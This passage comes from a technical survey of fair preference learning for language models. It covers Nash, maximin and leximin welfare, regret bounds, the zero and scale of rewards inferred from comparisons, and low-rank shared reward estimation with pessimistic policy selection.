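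These rates look mild partly because the product shrinks as M grows. If all values are 0.5, the product is 0.25 for two agents and 0.001 for ten. To keep the geometric mean at or above 0.45, an algorithm must bring the product within 0.048 of the optimum for two agents and within 0.00064 for ten. With three options and a regret of √(MKT), ignoring constants and lower-order terms, this takes about 2,700 rounds for two agents and 74 million for ten.

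*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) uses the geometric mean of the agents' values. Zhang et al. consider the product an unnatural measure of loss because, with M agents, multiplying all values by c multiplies the product by c^M but the geometric mean only by c. Their algorithm has a regret of about K^(2/M) × T^((M−1)/M), so the exponent of T is 1/2 for two agents, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

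The proof divides the rounds using a threshold s. If some agent's value under the chosen lottery is below s, welfare is at most s^(1/M), and the loss from overestimating it is little more than that. If every value is above s, the slope of the geometric mean is bounded, and ordinary error bounds apply. Raising s increases the bound on the loss from the first kind of round and reduces the bound for the second, and the two balance at s = K²/T.

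No algorithm can improve on the exponent of T. In the hard case that Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo construct, all agents but one get a reward of 1 from every option. The remaining agent gets an average of K/T from one hidden option and nothing from the others. T rounds are too few to find that option, so the algorithm can do no better than randomize evenly. It then loses (K/T)^(1/M) × (1 − K^(−1/M)) per round. The table compares this loss with the upper bound for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000.

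| Agents M | Upper bound per round, without constants and logarithms | Loss per round in the hard case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.036 |

Welfare cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound is almost useless for 50 agents. But the loss in the hard case peaks at 10 to 20 agents and then declines, because an even lottery secures a share K^(−1/M) of the best welfare, which approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. So the rate in T worsens with each additional agent, but the effect of having many agents at a fixed T remains unclear. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo leave the best dependence on K and M open.

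Randomizing keeps the loss small. An algorithm that had to commit to a single option in each round would lose 0.28 per round with 10 agents and 0.71 with 50. This is a concern for the theory of deterministic policies, which cannot hedge by randomizing.

Values near zero are harder to estimate from comparisons than from bandit rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their average is close to 0, they vary little, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo rely on this, and without it their regret bound for M agents would have the exponent (2M−1)/(2M), which is 0.95 for ten agents. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, by contrast, when a response is barely better than a group's worst one, members choose between the two almost at random, and the standard error of the estimated difference in value is about 2/√n after n comparisons of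 the pair. After 10,000 comparisons it is 0.02. If there are ten groups and the other nine values are 1, Nash welfare is 0 when the difference is 0 and 0.68 when it is 0.02, but these two cases are hard to distinguish because the differences are only one standard error apart.

One of their regret bounds, about √(KT log T), does not depend on M. It holds for Nash welfare and any other concave welfare function that never falls when an agent gains, provided the algorithm sees what every option would have given every agent in each round. However, this bound has a different target, the welfare of each round's realized rewards summed over rounds, so the algorithm never has to estimate a tiny long-run average.

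Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study the version with comparisons, where the algorithm shows two options in each round and every user reports which is better. They assume that each user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time. They score an option by twice its probability of beating that favourite, so scores range from 0 for an option that never beats the favourite to 1 for the favourite itself. For the product of the users' scores, they prove that every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times T^(2/3) × min(K, M)^(1/3) on some problem, and their own algorithms match the exponent of T.

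The exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because, to learn the scores, an algorithm can measure how much a user likes an option only by showing it against that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everybody else. An offline learner avoids this loss because the comparisons already exist, but its dataset needs to link each option to each group's favourite, directly or through shared features.

### Zero points and scales

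Comparisons leave a group's scale undetermined, as well as its zero. Suppose that group m chooses response a over response b with probability

σ(β_m × [R_m(s, a) − R_m(s, b)]),

where β_m measures how consistently its members choose. Doubling the rewards and halving β_m gives the same probabilities. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model hides the ambiguity by setting β_m = 1 for every group, so its estimates are really of β_m × R_m.

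This can distort the choice of policy in opposite directions under different welfare functions. Suppose two groups each get a reward of 1 from their own favourite option and 0 from the other's, but β is 2 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. The estimated rewards for the favourites are then 2 and 0.5. The two options have equal utilitarian welfare under the true rewards, but maximizing it under the estimates always selects group 1's favourite. The true maximin lottery is even, but the estimated one gives group 2's favourite a probability of 80% because group 2 appears to gain less from its favourite than group 1 does. The Nash lottery is even in both cases.

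A low β can come from disagreement within a group as well as from careless answers. If 70% of a country's annotators always choose one response and 30% always choose the other, the fitted difference in reward is only 0.85, as though every annotator had a mild preference for the first. Because people within a country differ so much, utilitarian welfare may give divided countries too little weight.

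| Objective | Add a different constant to each group's rewards | Multiply each group's rewards by a different positive factor |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Same best policy | Best policy can change |
| Nash | Best policy can change | Same best policy |
| Maximin and leximin | Best policy can change | Best policy can change |

Adding a constant to each group's utilities does not change which policy maximizes utilitarian welfare, because every policy's average shifts by the same amount. Nash welfare has the same maximizer after each group's utilities are rescaled, because every policy's geometric mean is multiplied by the same factor. Maximin and leximin compare utility levels between groups, so they require a common zero and scale.

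In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues subtract each group's lowest reward on a prompt for both Nash and maximin welfare. This removes the dependence on added constants, but maximin welfare still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. The choice of zero is also substantive, because it assigns zero utility to a group's worst candidate response.

Ahmed and Ghasemi's score supplies a zero and a scale without assuming a reward model, but using it can also change which policy has the highest Nash welfare. In the opening example, the two groups' rewards for the options A, C and B are (1, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1). Measured by rewards, the compromise C and a coin flip between A and B both have a Nash welfare of 0.50. Under the logistic formula, an option that is 1/2 below a group's favourite scores 0.76 and one that is 1 below scores 0.54. The coin flip then has a higher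 Nash welfare than C, 0.769 compared with 0.755.

### A constant that changes the answer

In their revised version, Zhong and colleagues still define Nash welfare by adding a constant C₀ to the rewards so that no group's value is negative. The choice of C₀ can change which policy is best, but no amount of comparison data can determine what C₀ should be, because adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect the comparisons.

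Suppose one option gives two groups rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives both groups −0.1. Nash welfare is √((C₀ + 1)(C₀ − 1)) for the first option and C₀ − 0.1 for the second.

| C₀ | Nash welfare of first option | Nash welfare of second option | Probability of first option in the best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 19% |
| 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 50% |
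| 10 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 100% |

A deterministic policy switches from the second option to the first at C₀ = 5.05. If lotteries are available, the policy chooses the first option with probability (C₀ − 0.1)/9.9 over this range, so every increase in C₀ changes the policy.

For large C₀, expanding the logarithm of the geometric mean gives

W ≈ C₀ + (average of the V_m) − (variance of the V_m) / (2C₀).

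The first term is the same for every policy, the second is utilitarian welfare, and the third is a penalty for inequality that vanishes as C₀ grows. In the example, the first option's average is higher by 0.1, but its variance of 1 gives it a penalty of 1/(2C₀). The penalty outweighs the advantage only when C₀ is below about 5. Maximizing Nash welfare with a large C₀ therefore leads to roughly utilitarian choices.

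The same expansion explains why a large C₀ makes estimation easier. Under the first option, the slope of Nash welfare with respect to the worse-off group's value is 2.3 when C₀ = 1.1 but 0.55 when C₀ = 10, close to the utilitarian slope of 1/2. Accuracy improves because changing C₀ changes the welfare function being estimated. A suboptimality bound for one C₀ therefore gives no guarantee for another, and someone has to choose C₀ on ethical grounds before the bound is meaningful.

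Setting the zero at the lowest reward has the same problem, because a terrible candidate response then has the same effect as a large C₀. Suppose that response X gives the groups 3.5 and 1, Y gives both 2, and the worst response gives both 0. The products are 3.5 for X and 4 for Y, so Y wins. If the language model also generates gibberish that nobody would choose and that both groups rate at −10, the products become 13.5 × 11 = 148.5 for X and 12 × 12 = 144 for Y, so X wins.

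### Leximin and the problem of ties

Leximin differs from maximin only when policies tie on their lowest value, and estimation error breaks these ties at random. Suppose one policy gives two groups values of 1 and 5, and another gives them 1 and 2. Maximin welfare is 1 for both policies. Leximin selects the first, which is at least as good for both groups. But if the algorithm underestimates the first policy's lowest value by 0.000001 and gets everything else right, it selects the second policy, and the better-off group gets 2 instead of 5. More data shrink the error but do not make its sign more predictable.

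A bound on maximin suboptimality does not reflect this, since the second policy has zero maximin suboptimality. The distinction is easy to miss because the March 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues' paper uses "leximin" for an objective that is only the lowest reward. Its theorem bounds the shortfall in that minimum but does not determine how the other groups fare.

No algorithm can guarantee the exact leximin policy either. In a second world, the first policy's values could be 0.999999 and 5, so leximin would select the other policy. A dataset of realistic size looks the same in both worlds, so whatever the algorithm chooses is wrong in one of them. The wrong choice reduces one group's value by 0.000001 in the second world and the other group's value by 3 in the first, but both count equally as failures to select the leximin policy.

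Power means rank any two fixed lists of positive values as leximin does once p is negative enough, but the margin can be tiny. At p = −10, the two policies score 1.07177 and 1.07167, so an error of about 0.0001 can still reverse the ranking. A more robust compromise is to maximize the lowest value plus a small multiple of the average. With a multiple of 0.1, the scores are 1.30 and 1.15, and errors below 0.068 in the group values cannot reverse the ranking. This objective is no longer leximin, since maximizing it can mean a small loss for the worst-off group in exchange for a large enough gain in the average.

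### Approximate leximin

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) look for a version of leximin that tolerates error. They study prediction models with an observed error rate for each group, so they aim to minimize the highest group error rate, then the second highest, and so on.

Under the obvious definition of approximate leximin, a model qualifies if its highest error, second-highest error and so on are each within a tolerance τ of those of the exact solution. Their counterexample has three groups and two models, which the learner may mix at random. The first model has errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second has (0.5 + 2τ, 0, 0.5). The exact solution is the first model alone, because any use of the second raises the highest error. If the learner overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error by τ, an even mixture, with errors of (0.5 + τ, 0.25, 0.25), becomes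 admissible and has the smallest second-highest error. Its third-highest error is then 0.25 instead of 0. An arbitrarily small mistake in the first step can therefore change the targets of the later steps, and these effects compound with more groups.

Diana and colleagues therefore keep, at each step, the models that are optimal up to some slack, which may differ between models. They accept a final model if it is nearly optimal at every step for at least one choice of slacks no larger than τ. Both the first model and the even mixture then qualify.

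Diana and colleagues also replace the j-th highest error with the sum of the j highest errors, so that an algorithm can find such a model. A mixture of two models can violate a constraint on the second-highest error that both models satisfy. For example, models with errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a second-highest error of 0, but an even mixture has one of 0.25. Constraining the sums avoids this problem. The two definitions agree when τ = 0, but their exact relationship for positive τ is unknown.

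The version with sums generalizes from a sample to the population. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error in the sample is within β of its true error for every group. A model that satisfies the definition for the first ℓ levels in the sample with tolerance τ then satisfies it in the population with tolerance τ + 2ℓβ, because a sum of up to ℓ errors can shift by ℓβ for the model and by another ℓβ for the best alternative. With ten groups, all ten levels and β = 0.01, the tolerance grows by 0.2.

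Membership in the accepted set carries over from the sample to the population, but that set can include poor policies. In the example with values of (1, 5) and (1, 2), a sample of any size may make the first policy's minimum look slightly too low. The second policy is then the exact solution in the sample, so the theorem implies that it satisfies the population definition with a small tolerance, even though the better-off group loses 3. A definition that is stable under sampling error has to allow this outcome, so it cannot guarantee that the sorted values are close to the best ones.

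Neither paper contains a bound for true leximin from comparisons. Zhong and colleagues bound only the minimum, and Diana and colleagues observe errors directly. The proof by Diana and colleagues relies only on the error estimates being uniformly accurate, so it would also apply to group values estimated from comparisons, once their zeros and scales were fixed. But the estimates must be accurate within β for every policy under consideration, and offline comparisons rarely cover more than a few policies that well.

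## Estimating group rewards that share a common structure

To maximize any of these welfare functions, an algorithm needs estimates of every group's reward weights. If it fits each group separately, the single-group lemma bounds each squared error by a multiple of (d + log(M/δ))/n, where the M is there because the bound must hold for all groups at once. With 1,000 features, every group then needs many thousands of comparisons. Zhong and colleagues try to reduce this number by assuming that the groups' preferences differ in only a few ways.

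### Weights in a common subspace

Suppose that groups judging replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" differ only in how much they value religious language and practical advice. A pre-trained model may represent each quality as a combination of hundreds of features. But once an algorithm knows the two combinations, two numbers describe each group. The general assumption is

θ_m = U α_m,

where U is a d × r matrix with orthonormal columns, the same for every group, and α_m is group m's own list of r coordinates. The columns of U span the shared subspace. Nobody knows U in advance, so the algorithm has to learn it from the comparisons.

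Estimating each group's reward separately involves Md unknowns, while the shared model has Mr coordinates and about r(d − r) unknowns for the subspace. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and M = 1,000, the shared model has about 10,000 unknowns instead of a million.

Joint maximum likelihood estimation chooses U and all the α_m together, to minimize the average loss over all Mn comparisons:

ℓ(U, α) = −(1/(Mn)) Σ_m Σ_i log σ(±(Uα_m)·x_{m,i}).

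Here x_{m,i} is the feature difference in group m's i-th comparison, and the sign depends on the choice, as before. Rotating U and the coordinates together leaves every θ_m unchanged, so the data cannot determine U, but the algorithm only needs the θ_m. The product Uα_m causes a more serious difficulty because it makes the loss non-convex. Simple descent methods reach the minimum with a single group, but here they may get stuck at a local minimum, and the guarantee covers only the global one.

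### The bound on each group's error

Let Σ_m be the covariance of the feature differences in group m's comparisons. In their revised version, Zhong and colleagues prove that if n is large compared with d + log(M/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every group satisfies

‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖²_{Σ_m} ≤ C × [r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)] / n.

- r²/n is the cost of learning a group's own coordinates from its own n comparisons. Estimating r numbers should cost only r/n, and the extra factor of r comes from the proof.
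- d r² log d/(Mn) is the cost of learning the subspace. All Mn comparisons contribute to this, so the cost per group falls as the number of groups rises.
- log(M/δ)/n is the cost of a guarantee that holds for every group simultaneously.

The constant C also absorbs the factor 1/γ² for the range of rewards, which applies to separate estimation too.

### From the total error to each group

The proof first bounds the total squared error over all groups. As in the single-group proof, it starts by showing that the error can be large only if the noise in the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the error. Let Θ* be the matrix with one column of true weights per group, and Θ̂ its estimate. Both have rank at most r, so their difference has rank at most 2r, and all the groups' errors lie in one subspace of 2r dimensions. Only the noise inside that subspace matters. Summed over the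 M groups, its square is about Mr/n, compared with about Md/n for the noise in all d dimensions.

This 2r-dimensional subspace depends on the noise, so the proof cannot treat it as fixed. Instead it lays out a finite grid of subspaces, fine enough that every possible subspace is close to one on the grid, and bounds the noise on all of them at once. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about rd log d, which gives

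Σ_m ‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖²_{Σ_m} ≤ C × [Mr + rd log d + log(1/δ)] / n.

Apart from the logarithms, this matches the number of unknowns.

One group can have a large error even when the total squared error is small, so the proof next bounds the error in the estimated subspace, which affects all groups. It uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a matrix's main directions can turn when its entries change. The squared distance between the estimated and true subspaces is at most about the total squared error divided by the smallest nonzero squared singular value of Θ*. When the groups spread evenly over the subspace, this squared singular value is about M/r. Multiplying the total squared error by r/M gives r² + (d r² log d)/M.

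The last step is to fit each group's r coordinates within the estimated subspace. Noise in the group's own comparisons adds (r + log(1/δ))/n to the squared error, and replacing δ with δ/M makes the bound hold for all M groups simultaneously.

In the March 2024 version, this last step treats the estimated subspace as independent of the group's comparisons, although those comparisons helped to determine it. This oversight is harmless when n exceeds d, because the extra noise is at most roughly √(d/n) times the subspace error, which the bound already includes.

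### A correction to the confidence term

The March 2024 theorem has r log(M/δ)/M where the revised one has log(M/δ). The March proof derives a term log(1/δ)/n from the noise in each group's own comparisons, but the final line drops it, as if the smaller term from the subspace bounded it. Dividing this noise by M was a mistake because other groups' comparisons cannot reduce it.

The correction matters most when r is small and M is large. With d = 1,000, r = 1, M = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and constants equal to one, the 2024 bound on every group's squared error is 1.7/n and the revised bound is 13.9/n. The revised figure is more realistic because each group has a single coordinate to estimate, and the largest of 10,000 independent, normally distributed errors is typically about four standard errors, so its square is about 15 times the variance. With r = 5 and M = 1,000, the correction raises the bound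 only from 198/n to 208/n.

The last line of the proof in the revised version supports the new term, but the old term still appears in several theorems in its appendix and in the radius of the confidence sets in its simulation.

### How many groups make sharing worthwhile

The next table compares the two bounds for d = 1,000, r = 5 and δ = 0.05, again with constants equal to one.

| Groups M | n × squared error, separate | n × squared error, shared | Separate error ÷ shared error |
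|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,007 | 3,486 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1,008 | 897 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 208 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,012 | 54 | 4.3 |

With 50 groups, the bound for sharing is worse than the bound for separate estimation. The two bounds are equal at about 177 groups. When r² is much smaller than d, the break-even point is close to r² log d groups for any n. The five countries of the Community Alignment dataset are too few for sharing to give the better bound even if r = 1, because log d is 8.3 for a language model with 4,096 features.

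These are upper bounds, though, and sharing may well help with 50 groups in practice. The bound on the total error is already lower with sharing. Averaged over 50 groups, it is 696/n, and there are only about 105 unknowns per group. Most of the apparent disadvantage comes from the factor of r that the proof introduces when it bounds an individual group's error using the total.

The simulation by Zhong and colleagues has d = 24, r = 3 and M = 24. If we omit log(M/δ), which is the same for both methods, the bound is 37.6/n for sharing and 24/n for separate estimation. Sharing would need 46 groups to have the smaller bound. The theorem therefore does not predict a benefit from sharing in this simulation, although the bound on the total error, at 12.5/n per group, allows for one.

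### Enough comparisons, and varied ones

The theorem in the March 2024 version assumes that n, the number of comparisons per group, is well above d, although the paper concludes that on the order of r² comparisons can be enough to learn each group's rewards. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, each group needs thousands of comparisons, even though r² is only 25. The proof needs this assumption because it requires every group's covariance matrix, Σ_m, to be within about 10% of its population value, Σ*, and a covariance matrix built from fewer than d comparisons is zero in some directions.

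This restricts the theorem to groups with enough data for separate estimation, so it does not cover the groups that would benefit most from borrowing data. In HUMAINE, for example, even the largest ethnic group cast fewer than four votes per feature if there are 4,096 features. The smallest cast about one vote for every three features, too few to meet the condition. Treating individual annotators as groups would raise M but leave each group with far too few comparisons.

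The theorem also assumes that all groups see pairs of responses from the same distribution, and that these pairs vary in every direction of the feature space. The first assumption may fail in real data, where groups may ask about different things or write in different languages. Let C_max and C_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ*, which are the variances of the feature differences in the most and least varied directions. Zhong and colleagues treat both as constants, but their ratio affects whether sharing is worthwhile.

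To compare subspaces, the proof converts errors in reward differences into distances between weights, and later converts them back. The two conversions can multiply the squared error by C_max/C_min. Separate estimation needs neither. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, a ratio of 40 raises the r² term from 25 to 1,000. That term alone is then as large as the whole bound for separate estimation, so sharing would not give a better bound however many groups there were. Features taken from a language model could easily have a ratio above 40, since pre-training doesn't force them to vary equally.

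### The group least like the others

The Davis–Kahan step relies on the diversity condition, which requires the matrix (1/M) Σ_m θ*_m θ*_mᵀ to have r nonzero eigenvalues within a constant factor of one another. Because Zhong and colleagues also assume that all the weight vectors have lengths of order one, each nonzero eigenvalue is then about 1/r. Diversity helps because a direction is easy to locate only if many groups' preferences vary along it.

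Suppose instead that M − 1 groups are spread evenly over r − 1 directions and the last group has a direction to itself. The matrix then has r − 1 eigenvalues of about 1/(r − 1) and one of 1/M. With r = 5 and M = 1,000, these are 0.25 and 0.001, whereas the condition requires about 0.2. The Davis–Kahan step now divides the total error by 1 instead of 200, and the bound rises to at least 39,500/n, compared with about 1,000/n for separate estimation.

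The bound may be loose, but only the last group's own comparisons contain any information about its direction. That direction must therefore be estimated in about d dimensions from n comparisons, exactly as it would be without the other groups. Adding more groups of the other types makes the condition fail by a wider margin, since the smallest eigenvalue is 1/M.

Sharing can also make this group's estimate worse, because developers have to choose r and may set it too low. If they set it to 4 in this example, the joint fit has to drop one direction, and the likelihood falls least if it drops the one that matters to only one group in a thousand. That group's estimated weights are then close to zero, as though its members were indifferent between all responses, and additional comparisons do not correct the error. The error would barely affect the average accuracy over all groups, but maximin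 welfare may depend entirely on this group.

### When the subspace is only approximate

Groups probably never differ in exactly r ways. If part of θ_m lies outside the subspace, sharing leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows. Suppose this part contributes 0.1 to the typical error in reward differences. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and M = 1,000, the squared error is roughly 0.01 + 208/n under sharing, compared with 1,010/n for separate estimation. Sharing is then better up to about 80,000 comparisons per group. For most real datasets, such a small misfit would be worth accepting.

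*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model by keeping its weight matrices fixed and adding a low-rank correction to each. The correction for user i is B W_i, where B is a d₁ × k matrix that all users share and W_i is a personal k × d₂ matrix. The method does not require the true parameters to have low rank. It also allows rewards that are not linear in fixed features, as long as they change smoothly with the parameters.

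They guarantee that the resulting policies are near-optimal up to a bias that depends on how diverse users' preferences are. This seems to conflict with the diversity condition, under which diversity helps. The likely explanation is that differences within the shared directions help locate those directions, while a rank-k correction cannot express differences outside them.

Sharing B also reduces the parameter count by a smaller proportion than sharing U does. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and k = 8, ordinary LoRA trains 65,536 parameters per user. Sharing B leaves each user with 32,768 parameters in W_i, so the reduction is at most half. In the linear model, each group has only r parameters of its own.

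Liu and colleagues tested their method on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 74.65% of choices correctly with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier methods. These gains in predicting choices do not show how much better a policy trained on the estimated rewards would be.

Another way to share data is to use what is known about each person. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024), by Lee, Sun and Liu, combines this information with low-rank structure. In a model of this type, a person with a list of characteristics c has the reward function c·Θφ(s, a), where Θ is a low-rank matrix common to everyone. The person's weights are Θᵀc, so their characteristics determine their coordinates in the shared subspace.

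The number of unknowns then does not grow with the number of people, and the model can predict a new person's rewards before that person has made any comparisons. However, two people with the same recorded characteristics receive the same estimate. If the characteristics are broad, such as nationality, the large differences within countries suggest that this estimate would often be wrong.

### Learned representations and new groups

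Park and colleagues relax the assumption of known features differently, by applying a function ψ, which may be nonlinear, to the pre-trained features to obtain k numbers. They give each user a separate set of k weights on these numbers, and estimate ψ and all the weights jointly by maximum likelihood, choosing ψ from a specified class such as a set of neural networks. Their number of users N, number of comparisons per user N_p, and k correspond to M, n and r.

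Their method gives each user a separate pessimistic policy. If we leave out the factors for the reward range and a small regularization term, the squared suboptimality for a user is at most a constant times the squared coverage coefficient times

k log(𝒩/δ) / (N N_p) + (k + log(N/δ)) / N_p.

Here 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward functions, counting all users' weights as well as ψ. For a linear ψ, log 𝒩 is about dk + Nk, ignoring logarithmic factors. Substituting this gives the rate that Zhong and colleagues obtain, (k² + dk²/N)/N_p.

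For a nonlinear ψ, the result depends on the strong assumption that if two functions in the class lead to similar rewards on average, then, after a rotation, their outputs are similar on every possible response. Park and colleagues prove that linear functions satisfy this when the features vary in all directions. Neural networks may not satisfy it, because two networks can have similar outputs on nearly all the data but different outputs on a rare response. The assumption therefore excludes the kind of error that made greedy choice fail in the four-response example.

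Park and colleagues also consider a new user who took no part in the original data collection. The algorithm keeps the learned ψ and fits only the new user's k weights. The bound is the same as before, except that log(1/δ) replaces log(N/δ) because it only has to hold for one person. The theorem assumes that the new user supplies as many comparisons as each of the others did, and for linear functions its conditions require about d of them. Far fewer should be enough, because only k directions matter once the subspace is fixed.

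For example, suppose that 1,000 groups with 20,000 comparisons each are used to estimate a subspace with d = 1,000 and r = 5. With constants equal to one, error in the subspace contributes about 0.010 to a new group's squared error. If the new group supplies 500 comparisons, estimating its coordinates adds 0.016, for a total of 0.026 and a typical error of about 0.16. The bound for estimating the group's reward separately from the same 500 comparisons is 1.4, which is useless if rewards range from 0 to 1. The new group benefits much more from sharing than the original groups do.

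Reusing a fixed ψ for a new group depends on that group's preferences lying in the subspace learned from the original groups. If the new group cares about formality and none of the original groups did, ψ may not represent formality at all, and the new group's comparisons cannot change ψ.

### The remaining factor of √r

Park and colleagues also adapt the single-group lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, replacing d with k. If coverage coefficients can be as large as Λ, every algorithm is suboptimal by at least a constant times Λ√(k/N_p) for each user on some problem. The bound comes from the difficulty of estimating a user's k weights, so it applies even to an algorithm given ψ.

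The upper bound for linear ψ is at least of order k/√N_p, larger by a factor of √k. For k = 5, closing this gap would reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of 2.2, or the number of comparisons by a factor of 5. Park and colleagues call their method near-optimal for general representations because log 𝒩 can be small. However, 𝒩 also counts the N users' personal weights, which contribute about Nk to log 𝒩 even if ψ is known. These weights alone make the squared bound at least of order k²/N_p, so the gap remains for other classes.

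Zhong and colleagues find the same gap of √r and relate it to an open problem in Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan's (2020) work on learning linear representations. The factor may come from the proof method. Much of the total error is in the groups' coordinates within the true subspace. This error cannot rotate the subspace, but the Davis–Kahan step counts it as if it could. Excluding it would reduce the r²/n term to r/n, in line with the lower bound. This argument is heuristic, and neither paper closes the gap.

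## Error bounds for the welfare-maximizing policy

Joint estimation produces estimated weights for each group and a bound on their error. To choose one policy from these estimates, Zhong and colleagues extend single-group pessimism and judge each policy by the lowest welfare that the groups' confidence sets allow.

### The pessimistic welfare algorithm

The algorithm takes labelled comparisons, a failure probability δ and the distribution of prompts. It has four steps.

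1. Estimate all groups' weights jointly by maximum likelihood, and compute the covariance matrix Σ_m of each group's feature differences.
2. For each group, form the confidence set Θ_m of all weights θ that have length at most B and satisfy ‖θ − θ̂_m‖_{Σ_m} ≤ f. The radius f is the bound on the estimation error, so with probability at least 1 − δ every set contains its group's true weights.
3. For each policy π, compute the pessimistic welfare, which is the minimum of W(θ_1·φ̄(π), …, θ_M·φ̄(π)) over all θ_1 in Θ_1, …, θ_M in Θ_M. As before, φ̄(π) stands for the average features of the policy's responses.
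4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic welfare.

Step 3 looks like a search over Md numbers at once, but it splits into M small problems. Each confidence set restricts one group's weights whatever the other groups' weights are, and none of the welfare functions falls when a group's value rises. Welfare is therefore lowest when every group's value is at its own minimum:

W_low(π) = W(L_1(π), …, L_M(π)), where L_m(π) = min over θ in Θ_m of θ·φ̄(π).

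If the limit on length does not bind, L_m(π) = θ̂_m·φ̄(π) − f ‖φ̄(π)‖_{Σ_m⁻¹}. This is the single-group formula without the reference vector v. Subtracting v would lower each group's value by a different amount, θ_m·v, so v can be subtracted only under utilitarian welfare.

### Three policies and two groups

Suppose the algorithm has to choose among three policies. Group 2 has rarely compared responses like those of policy X, so the margin of error for X in that group is large.

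| Policy | Estimated values (group 1, group 2) | Margins of error | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Y | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| Z | 0.95, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.25 |

The next table applies each welfare function first to the estimates and then to the lower bounds.

| Policy | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.775, then 0.500 | 0.775, then 0.433 | 0.75, then 0.25 |
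| Y | 0.625, then 0.525 | 0.624, then 0.524 | 0.60, then 0.50 |
| Z | 0.625, then 0.575 | 0.534, then 0.474 | 0.30, then 0.25 |

The estimates favor X under every welfare function. The lower bounds favor Z under utilitarian welfare and Y under the other two.

If group 2's true value for X is 0.30 and the other estimates are exact, choosing X loses 0.075 in utilitarian welfare, 0.13 in Nash welfare and 0.30 in maximin welfare. If the estimate for X is exact too, the pessimistic choice loses 0.15 under all three.

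### The bound and its common rate

The three-term argument from the single-group case also applies here. When every confidence set contains the true weights, the suboptimality is at most W(V_1(π*), …, V_M(π*)) − W(L_1(π*), …, L_M(π*)), the difference between the true welfare of the best policy π* and its pessimistic estimate. If X is the best policy in the example and its estimates are exact, this difference is 0.275 for utilitarian, 0.34 for Nash and 0.50 for maximin welfare.

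For each group, V_m(π*) − L_m(π*) is at most 2f times the group's coverage coefficient, ‖φ̄(π*)‖_{Σ_m⁻¹}. Let C* be the largest of these M coefficients. Substituting the estimation bound for f gives

Suboptimality ≤ constant × C* × √([r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)] / n).

In their revised version, Zhong and colleagues obtain this rate for utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare because the proof allows every group's value to be too low by the same amount, t = 2fC*, at the same time. Lowering all the values by t lowers their average and their minimum by exactly t. It lowers the geometric mean by more, but by at most a constant multiple of t if the values stay away from zero.

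The coverage condition is demanding because it takes the maximum over groups. Every group must have compared responses like those of π*, even a group that would have chosen something quite different. If 23 groups have a coefficient of 1 and one has a coefficient of 10, then C* is 10, although the proof for utilitarian welfare would work with the average, 1.4.

The common rate also hides a real advantage of utilitarian welfare. The algorithm treats it as plausible that all groups' estimates are too high together, whereas independent errors partly cancel in an average. Utilitarian welfare depends only on the average of the groups' weights. If the algorithm estimated each group separately and built a single confidence set around that average, the squared error would be about d/(Mn) in large samples. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and M = 1,000, that is 1/n, while the joint bound is 208/n. (This needs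 n to be large enough that the bias of maximum likelihood, which does not cancel, is negligible.)

The three objectives can lead to different policies even though they share the same rate, but sometimes the policies are nearly the same. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on. Utilitarian, Nash and leximin welfare led to similar average ratings and similar ratings from the participants who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attribute the similarity to the particular data.

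### The positivity constant and deterministic policies

Nash welfare satisfies the common rate because Zhong and colleagues add a constant C₀ to the rewards. Rewards lie between −BL and BL, and so do their lower bounds, because the confidence sets exclude weights longer than B. If C₀ = BL + v for some v > 0, all the shifted values lie between v and v + 2BL, and lowering them by t lowers the geometric mean by at most t(v + 2BL)/v. For BL = 1, the factor (v + 2BL)/v is 21 when C₀ = 1.1, 3 when C₀ = 2 and 1.2 when C₀ = 11. If C₀ = BL, the shifted values can reach zero and this argument gives no bound. A large C₀ strengthens the guarantee but, as already described, brings the objective close to utilitarian welfare.

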